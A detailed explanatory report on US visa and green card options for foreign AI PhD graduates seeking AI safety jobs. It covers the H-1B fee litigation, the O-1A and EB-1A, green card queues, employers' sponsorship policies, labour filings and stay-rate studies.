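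The $100,000 fee at first seemed to apply to every new H-1B petition, but on 20 October USCIS limited it to new petitions for people outside the United States, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Visa and immigration policy*. An employer did not owe the fee for a graduate who moved from OPT to an H-1B inside the country, provided she stayed until USCIS approved the change, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *First Circuit Denies Government's Request to Stay Decision*. She could then travel and collect an H-1B visa without her employer owing the fee, according to Brown Immigration Law's *Stay Permitting Collection of the $100K H-1B Fee Denied by First Circuit*.

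Three groups of plaintiffs sued over the $100,000 H-1B fee, with different results. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities lost in Washington on 23 December 2025, when a judge held that the president's power to restrict entry covered the fee. They appealed, and at a hearing in March two of the appeal judges seemed sceptical of part of the government's case, according to Eakin (2026, *DC Circ. Skeptical That Review Of $100K H-1B Fee Is Foreclosed*).

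On 8 June 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled for a coalition of states, finding that the $100,000 H-1B fee was a tax the administration had no authority to impose. Four days later, the government was allowed to charge the fee again while an appeals court considered whether to suspend the ruling, according to the University of Michigan International Center's *Federal Judge Blocks $100,000 Fee for H-1B Visa Applications* (2026). The appeals court refused to suspend it on 24 July, and the fee stopped applying again.

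On 18 September the president extended the payment requirement to 21 September 2027, but a judge in California blocked it on 30 September. The Justice Action Center, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says the order stops agencies from enforcing either the original or the extended requirement until they publish a proposal and take comments. The judge did not block the proclamation itself. DHS had suspended the requirement as of 23 November, according to AIP, so employers do not have to pay in December 2026 unless a court revives it.

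On 25 August 2026, DHS also proposed a separate fee that would matter more to someone in Nandini's position. Employers would pay $103,265 for every H-1B petition under the cap, on top of existing fees. Comments closed on 24 September, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS issues proposed rule imposing $103k fee on cap-subject H-1B petitions* (2026), but DHS has not finalized the proposal.

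| Case | $100,000 payment, now blocked | $103,265 fee, proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate changing from OPT inside the country, job under the cap | No | Yes |
| New recruit abroad, job under the cap | Yes, if revived | Yes |
| New recruit abroad, exempt employer | Yes, if revived | No |
| H-1B holder already counted under the cap, changing jobs inside the country | No | No |

DHS calculated the fee by dividing about $8.8 billion of government immigration costs by 85,000 petitions. It argues that employers can afford the fee because the median H-1B worker earned $133,000 in the 2025 fiscal year, or $798,000 over six years. The fee would be about 13% of that total, but the employer would have to pay it in full when filing, before knowing whether USCIS would approve the petition or how long the worker would stay.

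A large AI company could probably afford the cost, but a safety start-up with eight employees or a charity that fails the research test might not be able to. DHS expects that some small employers may file fewer petitions. It proposes to spare exempt employers the cost, so a non-profit that passes the research test would have a large cost advantage over a for-profit start-up doing the same work.

Exempt employers had no such protection from the earlier fee when they recruited from abroad. In the fee's first eight months, their initial petitions for workers who needed a consular visa fell by 91%, according to Congressional Research Service figures reported by IANS. That figure covers exempt employers in every field, including universities. It suggests that a safety non-profit would have hesitated to hire a researcher from London, but could still have hired one finishing a PhD at Berkeley.

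Even with an H-1B, Nandini's right to stay would be temporary. If she lost her job, she would normally have up to 60 days to find another employer, change status or leave. The administration has proposed ending this grace period.

### The O-1A

The O-1A has no cap, so employers can file at any time. It allows an initial stay of up to three years, and USCIS can extend it without a fixed maximum. An employer or an agent must file the petition. An agent can file for someone with several clients, so the O-1A accommodates a researcher with a series of contracts more easily than the STEM extension does.

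Federal regulations define extraordinary ability in science as expertise that places someone among "the small percentage" at the very top of the field. An applicant can show it with a major international award, such as a Nobel Prize, or with evidence for at least three of eight criteria.

| Criterion | What a safety researcher could offer |
|---|---|
| Recognised prizes for excellence | A best-paper award at a major machine learning conference |
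| Membership of bodies that require outstanding achievement | An elected fellowship, which is rare early in a career |
| Published material about her and her work | An article in a major outlet about her research |
| Judging other people's work | Peer review for conferences, with proof that she completed it |
| Original contributions of major significance | A test for deception that several AI companies use |
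| Scholarly articles | Papers in journals or conference proceedings |
| A critical role at a distinguished organisation | A detailed letter from an AI company about a project that depended on her |
| High pay | A contract, compared with local pay for the same occupation |

A new PhD from a good department will often have published papers and reviewed other people's, which can help meet two of the three criteria needed for an O-1A. The third usually takes more effort. High pay may be the simplest for Nandini, because the O-1A accepts evidence of what she will earn. A researcher at a non-profit might instead ask outside experts to explain how they have used her work.

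Meeting three criteria does not guarantee approval, because USCIS then decides whether the evidence as a whole shows that the candidate is near the top of their field. Two reviews for a small workshop might count as judging, but would do little to persuade an officer at this second stage.

Much of safety researchers' work appears as blog posts or company reports, which an immigration officer may not accept as scholarly articles. Some tests of dangerous capabilities are confidential, so a researcher may have done important work that she cannot use as evidence. She can reduce the problem by publishing a version of her methods at a conference and asking people outside her organisation to describe specifically how they used them.

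### Petitioning for a green card

An employer that sponsors a green card usually has to test the labour market first to show that no suitable American worker is available. Two categories let Nandini skip this test and file the petition herself, whether she is on OPT, between jobs or working on a grant.

The EB-1A is for people with extraordinary ability. It requires sustained national or international acclaim, and evidence of either a major award or at least three of ten criteria. Eight of the criteria closely resemble those for the O-1A, and the other two concern artistic exhibitions and commercial success in the performing arts. USCIS then weighs the whole record, as it does for the O-1A. Nandini must also show that she will continue to work in her field.

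The O-1A and EB-1A criteria overlap, so a researcher can reuse much of her O-1A petition when she applies for an EB-1A green card, but approval of one does not guarantee approval of the other. For example, a job offer with high pay may help with the O-1A, while the EB-1A salary criterion counts only pay she has already earned. She may need a few more years of citations, invited talks and awards before she applies for the EB-1A.

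The other category is the EB-2 national interest waiver. EB-2 is for people with an advanced degree or exceptional ability, and the waiver removes the need for a job offer and a labour-market test. USCIS applies a three-part test from *Matter of Dhanasar*, a 2016 administrative decision. The applicant must show that her proposed work has substantial merit and national importance, that she is well placed to advance it, and that, on balance, waiving the usual requirements would benefit the United States.

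The test covers what Nandini plans to do as well as what she has achieved. "Working as a machine learning engineer" would be a weak plan because it describes an occupation. A plan to develop ways of detecting deception in AI models used by hospitals and government agencies would give an officer more to assess. She could cite government documents on AI security as evidence that the work is important, and her thesis, papers, funding and letters from likely users as evidence that she can carry it out. For the third part of the test, she could argue that her methods would help many organisations, whichever one employed her.

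USCIS guidance favours people with doctorates in important technical fields, but a PhD in AI is not sufficient on its own. A safety researcher with three solid papers may have a good waiver case even if she has little chance at EB-1A. No approval rates specific to safety researchers are public for either category.

### The queues for Indian and Chinese nationals

An approved green card petition gives Nandini a place in a queue, but it does not let her stay or work in the US while she waits. The US offers about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for workers' spouses and children, and people born in any one country can generally receive no more than 7% of them. Unused green cards can go to people born in oversubscribed countries. Her wait depends on her country of birth, so becoming a Canadian citizen would not shorten it. Marrying someone born in France might, because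 couples can use either spouse's country of birth.

Each month the State Department publishes cut-off dates for green cards. A person can receive a green card only if she joined the queue before the cut-off for her category and country. These were the dates for October 2025, the first month of the 2026 fiscal year.

| Category | Born in India | Born in mainland China | Born in most other countries |
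|---|---|---|---|
| EB-1, including EB-1A | 15 February 2022 | 22 December 2022 | No queue |
| EB-2, including the waiver | 1 April 2013 | 1 April 2021 | 1 December 2023 |

An Indian researcher at the front of the EB-2 queue had therefore waited more than 12 years, compared with about three and a half in EB-1. Someone who joins now may wait much longer, because so many applicants have joined since 2013. The cutoff dates can also move forward or backward.

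The difference makes EB-1A worth a serious attempt for Nandini, even if the waiver is easier to get. She could apply for the waiver first and for EB-1A once her record is stronger. She would normally keep the priority date from the waiver petition, so a petition approved in 2028 could shorten her wait in the EB-1 queue years later.

She would still need a temporary status while she waited. An H-1B holder who has an approved green card petition and is waiting in a queue can get extensions beyond the usual six years, and the O-1A has no six-year limit. A colleague born in Brazil with the same record could get a green card much sooner. If there were no EB-1 queue for people born in Brazil, he could file his green card application at the same time as the petition and get a work permit while he waited for the decision.

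Filing a green-card petition early can cause a problem for someone still on OPT if she travels abroad and needs a new F-1 visa to return. An F-1 visa requires her to intend to leave the US, and the officer could refuse her because the petition is evidence that she wants to stay permanently. The H-1B has no such requirement, so she may prefer to get that status before filing, or to file early and not travel abroad until she has it.

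## What safety employers' job adverts and visa filings show

Nandini can petition for some green cards herself, but for an H-1B she needs an employer willing to file. Safety employers often state their visa sponsorship policy in job adverts, and the Labor Department publishes records of the wage forms that employers submit before an H-1B petition. Both sources cover organisations she would apply to, so they are more specific to AI safety than most data on foreign graduates.

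### Employers that offer to sponsor

Anthropic's March 2026 advert for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* has one of the fuller statements on visas. The company says it sponsors them but cannot do so successfully for every role and every candidate. It promises to make "every reasonable effort" to get a visa for anyone it offers a job, and it retains an immigration lawyer. This suggests that the company chooses whom it wants before working on the visa, which is the better order for Nandini. But she has to guess which roles and candidates are difficult to sponsor.

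In March 2025 Anthropic told applicants that operations roles were "especially difficult to support". It gave no reason, but the H-1B's degree requirement is much easier to meet for a research engineer than for an office manager. The 2026 alignment advert omits the remark, but the degree requirement still applies.

In its August 2026 advert *Research Scientist*, FAR.AI, a research non-profit with offices in Berkeley, offers to sponsor visas for in-person employees. The in-person condition excludes few people who need a US visa, since people who work remotely from abroad do not need one.

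In two adverts from March, one for researchers and one for an infrastructure engineer, METR (2026) told applicants without US work permission that it "can likely sponsor a cap-exempt H-1B visa". It repeated the offer in late August in its advert *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*. For Nandini, this is more useful than a company's promise to enter her in the lottery. It is also better evidence than the forum recollections about Redwood that safety non-profits can use the exemption, because METR is describing petitions it would file itself. METR can only say "likely" because USCIS decides each case.

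METR is less encouraging about non-technical roles. It says there is only a "small chance" that it could sponsor someone for one, and that it would try only for exceptional candidates. This comes from a general notice first posted in January 2023 and still on its job feed in June 2026.

An older, undated notice from METR matters more for new graduates. METR offered sponsorship for an engineering lead, a senior software engineer and a human data lead, but not for a research assistant. Many of the research assistants it had hired earlier that year had become full-time researchers. METR didn't explain why it wouldn't sponsor assistants, but it may have been because the job was fully remote. A graduate on OPT needed no sponsorship to start, so she could have applied for the assistant job and asked about H-1B sponsorship once METR wanted her as a researcher.

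Visa problems can also come up before an offer. On its careers page in December 2026, METR described in-person work trials of about two days and said it paid for tests and trials "subject to visa and other restrictions". A student whose OPT has not started should ask her school official before agreeing to a paid trial.

Some jobs that offer visa sponsorship call for more experience than a new graduate has. For example, METR wanted its infrastructure engineer to have at least eight years of experience.

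### Employers that do not mention visas

OpenAI offers help with relocation in two adverts, *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* (September 2026) and *Researcher, Alignment* (November 2026), but neither mentions visa sponsorship. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind*, posted in August 2026, does not mention it either. In its *Research Engineer/Scientist* advert, from about July 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, invites current PhD students to apply but does not mention visas.

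An applicant has good reason to ask OpenAI about visa sponsorship before ruling the company out. In October 2026 OpenAI was recruiting a manager to lead its strategy on US permanent residence, according to its advert *Global Mobility Manager, Strategic Initiatives*. It also filed 165 wage forms for foreign workers in 2025, up from 28 in 2023, according to *OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a page by Ellis, a firm that sells immigration services to employers and republishes Labor Department records. Those forms cover every kind of job at OpenAI, so the totals don't show how many were for safety researchers.

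Redwood Research did not mention visas on its careers page in November 2026. The same month, the careers charity 80,000 Hours gave the organisation a "Visa sponsorship" label on its job board page, *Redwood Research*. The label covers the whole organisation, whose openings included an IT administrator and a people operations lead as well as researchers, so Nandini would still need to ask whether Redwood would sponsor a visa for her particular job.

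The Center for AI Safety required its autumn 2026 interns to be enrolled at a university, according to its advert *Research Engineer Intern*. A foreign student at an American university would normally have needed CPT to take the internship, but SEVP restricted CPT less than four weeks after applications closed on 31 July. Employers can do little about that restriction.

The adverts also list pay, which affects an applicant's chances in the weighted H-1B draw. METR advertised $285,548 to $503,116 for researchers. 80,000 Hours lists research jobs at Redwood at $350,000 to $850,000, and says Redwood has at most ten employees. Google DeepMind offered $174,000 to $253,000 before bonus and equity, and the Center for AI Safety offered $140,000 to $200,000. Some small safety organisations could therefore compete well in the draw if they ever had to use it.

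### Counting the labour filings

Employers file the wage form, called a Labor Condition Application, for the H-1B and a few similar visas, including the E-3 for Australians. The Labor Department publishes its decisions on these applications every quarter, and Ellis copies them onto pages for individual employers. The counts below come from Ellis' pages *Center for AI Safety, Inc*, *FAR AI, Inc* and *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, usually known as MIRI, is a small non-profit in Berkeley and one of the oldest AI safety organisations.

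| Organisation | Period | H-1B: research and engineering | H-1B: other jobs | E-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | 2023 to 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| FAR.AI | 2022 to January 2026 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| MIRI | 2017 to 2025 | 12 | 1 | 5 |

Ellis labels all of these filings H-1B, but H-1B case numbers begin with I-200 and E-3 case numbers with I-203. The counts include a few applications that the employers later withdrew. They may also include mistakes by the vendor, though anyone can look up the case numbers in the department's own files.

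The Center for AI Safety submitted visa filings for a research engineer and a programme director on 3 November 2025, and FAR.AI also filed that winter. Both organisations kept filing after the $100,000 visa fee took effect in September 2025. The records do not show whether the workers were already in the country, so it is unclear whether the fee would have applied to them. Eight months after its November filings, the Center for AI Safety did not mention visas in its research advert.

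Nine of the 32 H-1B filings were for jobs outside research and engineering, including those for several project managers and FAR.AI's chief executive. This shows that small non-profits do sometimes try to sponsor people in such jobs, despite the warnings from METR and Anthropic. But several of the jobs were senior, so the filings are weak evidence that a new graduate could find sponsorship for operations work.

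FAR.AI's filing dates are what one would expect from an employer exempt from the H-1B cap. None of its 15 H-1B filings fell between April and June, the main filing season for lottery winners. Nationally, more than half of the applications received from October 2025 to June 2026 arrived in those three months, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *LCA (H-1B, H-1B1, and E-3) Temporary Specialty Occupations Program* (2026). The dates do not prove that FAR.AI is exempt, because any employer can file at other times of year to extend an H-1B or to hire someone who already has one.

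Green-card filings are much rarer. Ellis' *Center for AI Safety* and *FAR AI, Inc. PERM & Green Card Filings* list no applications for PERM, the labour-market test, and Ellis lists only two for OpenAI in 2025. Researchers at all three organisations may have green cards through the EB-1A or the national interest waiver, which these records don't include. Still, Nandini can't count on a small non-profit to take her through PERM.

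### Why a filing is not a visa or a hire

The Labor Department checks little more than the employer's promises about pay and working conditions. It denied 2,557 of the 437,496 applications it processed between October 2025 and June 2026, or about 0.6%. The 409,668 it certified covered 830,710 positions. One subsidiary of the chipmaker Qualcomm accounted for 71,203 of those positions, close to the entire annual H-1B cap of 85,000. Employers evidently get approval for many more positions than they fill.

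A certified application may never lead to an approved petition. C3 AI, a business software company outside AI safety, had 106 certified applications and 79 approved petitions in 2025, according to MyVisaJobs, a website that compiles visa records. Only 28 of those approvals were for new H-1B employment; the others included extensions and people changing employers.

One person can also account for several filings. MIRI filed for a lead researcher at a salary of $114,000 in April 2023 and again in March 2025, both times for an E-3 visa, which looks like a renewal. In August 2024 it filed for a technical governance researcher at $120,000. It later withdrew that application, and in January 2025 it filed another with the same title and salary.

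Salaries USA's *Redwood Research Group, Inc* lists ten H-1B positions in 2022, nine of which are identical entries for a machine learning researcher in Berkeley on $96,970, dated 15 February. These could be nine hires, one application covering up to nine jobs, or the same row copied by mistake. An outsider cannot easily tell which, because the U.S. Department of Labor removes workers' names and long descriptions of job duties before it publishes the files.

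OPT hires don't appear in these files, because the Labor Department has no part in hiring someone on OPT. Suppose FAR.AI hired Nandini in July 2027 and prepared an H-1B petition early in 2030. She would have worked there for two and a half years before the Labor Department had any record of her. If she moved to an O-1A instead, or left the country when her OPT ended, she would never appear. A filing for a graduate leaving OPT also looks the same as one for a researcher hired from London.

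### Checking E-Verify

For the STEM extension, Nandini needs an employer that uses E-Verify. Past H-1B filings don't show whether an employer does, because the H-1B doesn't require E-Verify. Anthropic, METR, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Center for AI Safety do not mention E-Verify in the research adverts described above.

Frog Hire's page *OpenAI* labels the company an E-Verify employer. This label needs checking, since vendors can differ even on simple counts. For 2026, Frog Hire lists 239 labour filings by OpenAI and Ellis lists 165, perhaps because they define the year differently or updated their pages at different times.

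Students can look up an employer in the government's E-Verify search. They should first ask for the legal name of the entity that would employ them, which may differ from the name on the advert. For example, OpenAI's labour filings are under OpenAI OpCo, LLC, and Redwood's are under Redwood Research Group, Inc.

### What these records cannot measure

The adverts cannot show how often a good candidate loses a safety job because she needs a visa. Anthropic's caveat about roles and candidates would be equally true whether sponsorship failed for one recruit in a hundred or one in three. Estimating the rate would require an employer to publish how many offers it made to people who needed visas and how many of those people started work. Even then, the figures would leave out anyone who didn't apply because they saw no mention of sponsorship.

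The filings also can't show what share of the safety workforce is foreign. Ellis lists 18 filings and 15 employees for MIRI, so dividing filings by staff would give a share of 120%. The filings cover nine years and probably include renewals and people who have since left.

Training programmes know who their participants are, but they do not always publish those details. Anthropic reports that more than 40% of the people in earlier rounds of its safety fellowship received full-time offers from the company, but its announcement does not give their nationalities or where they had studied. Such a breakdown would still have missed many foreign applicants, since the current fellowship takes only people who already have permission to work.

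Job adverts and visa filings don't show what share of safety researchers are on OPT. Employers could calculate the share for their own staff, because they have to check each new employee's permission to work.

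## Career histories of foreign AI PhD graduates

In career studies, researchers take a group of graduates and calculate the stay rate, the share still in the United States some years after the degree. This method counts people who left the country before an employer filed for them, whom labour filings leave out. Several studies do this for foreigners with PhDs in AI or computer science, but none separates out the people who went into AI safety.

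### Five and ten years after the PhD

Around 2019, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, collected career data on 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates of American universities. About 90% of the foreign graduates took a job in the United States, and more than 80% stayed for at least five years. Stay rates were above 90% for students from India, China, Iran and Taiwan, and about 75% for Europeans. Of those who left, fewer than one in five went to China, and most went to American allies and partners such as Britain, Canada and Singapore.

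The 2,000 graduates included Americans, so fewer than 2,000 were foreign. The foreign graduates also finished when AI safety had far fewer paid jobs than it has now, so few of them could have gone straight into one.

A later CSET brief, *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022), covered all of science and engineering. It used a National Science Foundation survey that asks people with American PhDs where they live, and estimated that 77% of the roughly 178,000 foreigners who earned STEM PhDs between 2000 and 2015 were living in the United States in February 2017. The figure for computer science and mathematics was 76%. Both figures combine 16 graduating classes, so they mix people who had graduated less than two years earlier with people who had graduated 17 years earlier.

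The same survey covered immigration status, which career studies based on CVs or publications usually cannot. Of the 2012 to 2015 graduates, 44% were still in the country on temporary status in 2017 and 32% had green cards. Of the 2004 to 2007 graduates, only 6% still had temporary status, 39% had green cards and 30% had become citizens. The rest had left. Most of those who stayed had therefore settled permanently within about a decade.

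Nandini may not be able to follow the same timetable. Among Indians who graduated between 2004 and 2007, 12% were still on temporary status, compared with 5% of Chinese graduates. Everyone in the Indian green card queue in 2021 had joined it in 2010 or later, so the long waits had barely begun to affect the people in this study.

People who have moved abroad are also harder to reach by survey, and if they do not reply, the estimated stay rate can be too high. Corrigan and colleagues planned to use the 2019 round of the survey but used the 2017 round instead after the foundation warned that graduates living abroad had been less likely to respond.

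The foundation's statistics office, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), has since published stay rates for 1 February 2023. The table gives a selection from its *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026), which covers people who were on temporary visas when they graduated.

| Group | 2017–19 graduates, after about five years | 2012–14 graduates, after about ten years |
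|---|---|---|
| All science and engineering | 73% | 68% |
| Computer and mathematical sciences | 75% | 76% |
| Engineering | 80% | 71% |
| Social sciences | 49% | 49% |
| Citizens of India, all fields | 86% | 75% |
| Citizens of China, all fields | 83% | 85% |
| Citizens of South Korea, all fields | 50% | 45% |
| Citizens of European countries, all fields | 63% | 57% |

There was no sign of an exodus up to early 2023. NCSES's five-year rate for 2023 is 73%, compared with CSET's 77% for 2017, but NCSES includes social scientists and CSET did not. Without them, the five-year rate in the table is also about 77%. NCSES's *Science and Engineering Indicators* gives a slightly lower five-year rate for 2021, 71%, and finds no statistically significant change in the ten-year rate.

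The most recent graduates in the five-year column finished in June 2019, more than three and a half years before the count, so their OPT had run out even with the STEM extension. Nearly everyone still in the country must have found another basis for staying. The 75% figure for computer scientists is therefore a rough historical measure of how many managed to stay after OPT ended, although it leaves out anyone who could have stayed but chose not to.

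The two columns cover different graduating classes, so the Indian figures do not show that 11% of Indian graduates leave between their fifth and tenth years. The 2012 to 2014 graduates may have left at a higher rate from the start. NCSES does not give a rate for Indian computer scientists in this table, so Nandini has to guess it from the Indian and computing figures.

Stay rates differ more by nationality than by field. People born in India and China face the longest green card queues, yet they stay more often than Europeans and South Koreans, who can usually get a green card sooner. Visa rules cannot explain this pattern. It fits better with earlier research, cited by Corrigan and colleagues, finding that graduates are more likely to stay when they have fewer job prospects and social ties at home. A stay rate is therefore a poor measure of how many people the visa system turned away, because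 a German who went home to a professorship and an Indian who was not selected in three H-1B lotteries both count as leavers.

The social science rate of 49% is relevant to AI policy, where many people have degrees in politics or economics. Some of those degrees do not qualify for the STEM extension, which leaves graduates less time to find a sponsor. Social scientists may also have better reasons to go home, and the table cannot separate these two explanations.

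Plans at graduation are a less reliable guide to who stays. *Trends in U.S. Intention-to-Stay Rates of International Ph.D. Graduates* (Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham, 2020) found that 87% of foreign computer science PhD graduates in 2017 intended to live in the United States the following year. The 75% in the NCSES table includes mathematicians, who were less likely to plan on staying, but some of the gap probably comes from people who changed their minds or could not stay.

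Master's graduates far outnumber PhDs but are harder to track because the foundation's survey covers only PhDs. CSET estimated that American universities were producing about 44,000 foreign master's graduates a year in AI-related fields, compared with 3,000 PhDs. *Most international graduates of American universities ultimately leave the U.S.* (O'Brien, 2024) compared the number of foreign graduates living in the country in 2021 with the number of degrees universities awarded to foreign students between 2012 and 2020. It put the stay rate across all subjects at about half for master's graduates and three-quarters for PhDs.

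His master's figure is probably too low. He counted people living in the country by their most recent degree but counted every degree that universities awarded, so someone who earned a master's and then a PhD, and stayed, appears as a master's graduate who left and a PhD graduate who stayed. Even so, the gap between a half and three-quarters is large enough to matter to a student choosing between the two degrees.

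### Departures over 15 years

Someone born in India may wait more than ten years for a green card, so a ten-year stay rate may be measured before her immigration status is settled. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers the longest period, and it tracks scientists through their publications rather than survey responses.

The researchers started with about 800,000 STEM dissertations from American universities between 1980 and 2019. A machine-learning model matched each graduate to later papers, using the wording of the thesis, the supervisor's name and other clues. The addresses on those papers showed where the graduate worked. If foreign addresses outnumbered American ones for two years in a row, the researchers counted the graduate as having left the United States. They checked this rule against career histories that some scientists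 had posted themselves. About 85% of the departures the rule identified were real, and it identified about 80% of all real departures.

About 10% of graduates had left after five years, 20% after ten and 25% after 15. Among those with AI-related theses who graduated between 2000 and 2009, between 20% and 30% had left after 15 years. The researchers excluded later graduates, who had not yet reached that point. The paper describes the AI rate as above average, so it exceeds the general rate of 25% by at most about five percentage points.

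The headline figure of 25% is the departure rate for all graduates, including Americans who moved abroad, and not for foreigners alone, because the researchers could not link graduates to their nationality. Foreigners earned 40% to 45% of these PhDs from the early 1990s on. If every leaver had been foreign, the 20% of graduates who had left after ten years would equal 44% to 50% of the foreign graduates. The NCSES figure for foreigners who had left after about ten years is much lower, at 32%.

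The difference could be because some of the people who left were Americans and because the study covers only graduates with at least five matched papers, about 528,000 people. Active publishers are not typical graduates. A computer scientist who joins an American company straight after the PhD may never publish five papers, so the study would miss her decision to stay, while it would include a professor who moves to Singapore and keeps publishing.

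Because of this bias, the study is better evidence about academics who work on AI safety than about engineers on safety teams at companies, which publish selectively. Its AI figure also describes people who finished by 2009, before most of today's AI companies existed. A 2027 graduate has many more reasons to stay in San Francisco than they had.

### The Carnegie follow-up

The most recent evidence on individual AI researchers concerns people from China. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, draws on an earlier sample of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. Exactly 100 of them had a first degree from China and were at American institutions at the time. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where those 100 were working in 2025.

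Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to institutions in other countries. Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. More than half of the 41 were at one of seven large technology companies, including Google and Nvidia.

Few graduates went to China, but those who did were prominent. Stay rates don't reflect this because they count every graduate equally. Five became professors at leading universities, two took senior posts at large technology companies, and two founded companies. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his bachelor's degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and wrote widely cited papers during his PhD at Carnegie Mellon. In 2023 he returned to China and started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi language models.

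If departures were spread evenly over the six years, about 2.3% of the group left each year (0.977⁶ is about 0.87). That rate is low for a period that included the pandemic, a series of prosecutions of Chinese researchers and long visa delays.

With only 100 people, chance alone could have moved the result by several percentage points. If they were a random sample of a larger population, the 95% confidence interval for the 87% stay rate would be about 79% to 92%, using Wilson's formula. For the ten returns out of 100, it would be about 6% to 17%. Both intervals assume that each researcher decided independently, so the uncertainty would be larger if colleagues moved together to a new company.

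The range accounts for sampling error but not for how researchers got into the sample. They needed a paper at a conference that rejects about four in five submissions. Such a paper helps with an O-1A visa or an EB-1A green card, so these researchers had better legal options than most graduates. They also had to be at an American institution in 2019, which excludes anyone who had already tried and failed to stay after a PhD. The sample also mixed students with people further into their careers, some of whom had probably settled permanently long before.

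All three effects push the rate up, so 87% is not a good estimate of Nandini's own chance of staying in the country after OPT. It measures only the share of established or very promising researchers who stay over six years.

The definition of an American institution may raise the rate a little further. In the original sample, MacroPolo (2020), a research group at the Paulson Institute, defined institutions by where they are headquartered. If Sheehan and Zhuang kept that definition, they would count a researcher who moved from Seattle to an American company's Beijing office as having stayed.

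The results also do not apply directly to other nationalities. Chinese PhD graduates stay at higher rates than most, so a similar list of French or Korean authors would probably show more departures. NeurIPS accepts papers from every branch of machine learning, including AI safety, but the sample does not record who worked on safety.

### Keeping researchers and attracting new ones

Carnegie's follow-up includes only researchers who were already at American institutions, so it shows how many stayed in the country but not how many new ones came. Fewer new researchers can come even while nearly all the existing ones stay.

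The conference samples give some idea of the second half. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeats MacroPolo's earlier exercise with NeurIPS 2022 authors. The table combines its figures with those from Sheehan and Zhuang.

| Share of sampled authors | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
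| With a first degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| Working outside their home country | 55% | 42% |

The American share fell by 17 points between 2019 and 2022, mostly because of growth at Chinese institutions. The number of researchers at American institutions probably rose. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022. If the number of authors grew in proportion, American institutions had about a third more authors in 2022 than in 2019, and Chinese institutions had nearly five times as many.

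Some of that growth came from people who might once have moved to America. Sheehan and Zhuang note that more Chinese researchers were staying in China for graduate school and work. MacroPolo found a similar but smaller change in India. In 2019, nearly all authors with Indian undergraduate degrees had gone abroad, but by 2022 a fifth of such authors were working in India.

A newer sample suggests that the trend has continued. According to Hvylya's *America's brain drain accelerates as one rival quietly pulls its scientists back*, an analysis by *The Economist* found that about a third of the Chinese-educated authors at the leading AI conference were in China in 2019, and more than two-thirds in 2025. The share who had returned after earning graduate degrees abroad more than doubled. This increase seems slightly at odds with Carnegie's ten out of 100, but both can be true because *The Economist*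 counted returnees from every country and at every career stage, while Carnegie followed one group that had been at American institutions in 2019.

None of these samples counts arrivals in the United States. A researcher who stayed in Beijing may have been denied a US visa, declined an offer from Stanford, or never considered applying.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), includes figures on movement between countries. They come from Zeki, a company that identifies AI researchers and inventors from their papers, datasets and models. The 12-month average of US arrivals minus departures was 26.0 in 2025, down from a peak of 324.6 in 2022. India had the largest net loss in 2025, at 16.9, though its losses had been far larger a few years earlier.

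The accompanying web page, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), describes this as a fall in the number of AI researchers and developers "moving to the United States", by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the last year. But the chart beside that claim shows net flows, which can fall sharply even when arrivals don't change. Suppose 1,000 researchers arrive in one year and 870 leave, for a net gain of 130. If 1,000 arrive the next year and departures rise by 12% to 974, the net gain falls by 80% to 26.

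The index is good evidence that the United States is gaining far fewer AI researchers than before, but weak evidence about whether new people have stopped coming or existing ones have started to leave. Zeki's data also exclude talent in China, the country where this question matters most.

Departures may well have risen. *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey, 2026) reports that the share of foreign physics PhD graduates who left the country after their degree rose from 16% in the 2023–24 academic year to 29% in 2024–25. The overall increase in departures was the largest in a single year for three decades. *Physics PhDs Are Leaving the US at a Record-high Rate* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who left also rose, from 9% to about 12%. Visa policy is unlikely to explain the rise among Americans, so cuts to research funding probably account for part of the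 rise among foreign graduates as well.

It would be a mistake to apply the 29% to AI safety, because physics depends more on public grants than AI does and fewer companies compete to hire physicists who lack grants. But the rate had been fairly stable for years before it nearly doubled in one, and the NCSES figures stop in February 2023, two years before the restrictions that began in 2025. Nobody has published an equivalent count for AI PhDs who graduated in 2025 or 2026.

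### From the PhD to a safety job

MacroPolo found in 2020 that most foreign AI researchers at American companies and universities had originally come to the country for graduate school. For those who want to work on safety, the PhD provides a legal basis for staying, and each stage also makes the next one easier to reach.

Nandini depends first on her supervisor, who has a large say in which projects get funding and computing time and can introduce her to people who work on deception in language models. If he doesn't study deception himself, she may need a co-author at another university to teach her what the field already knows. Her papers can help her get a summer internship with a safety team, which will then already know her work when it has a vacancy.

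A graduate can move into safety later in her career. Many of the 87 researchers who remained at American institutions in Carnegie's sample moved from universities to companies during the six years. Someone could likewise spend her OPT years on ordinary machine learning, get an H-1B through the lottery, and later join a safety team without entering the lottery again. Safety employers can therefore hire foreign PhD graduates who stayed for any reason, even years afterwards, and a fall in the general stay rate would leave fewer of them to hire.

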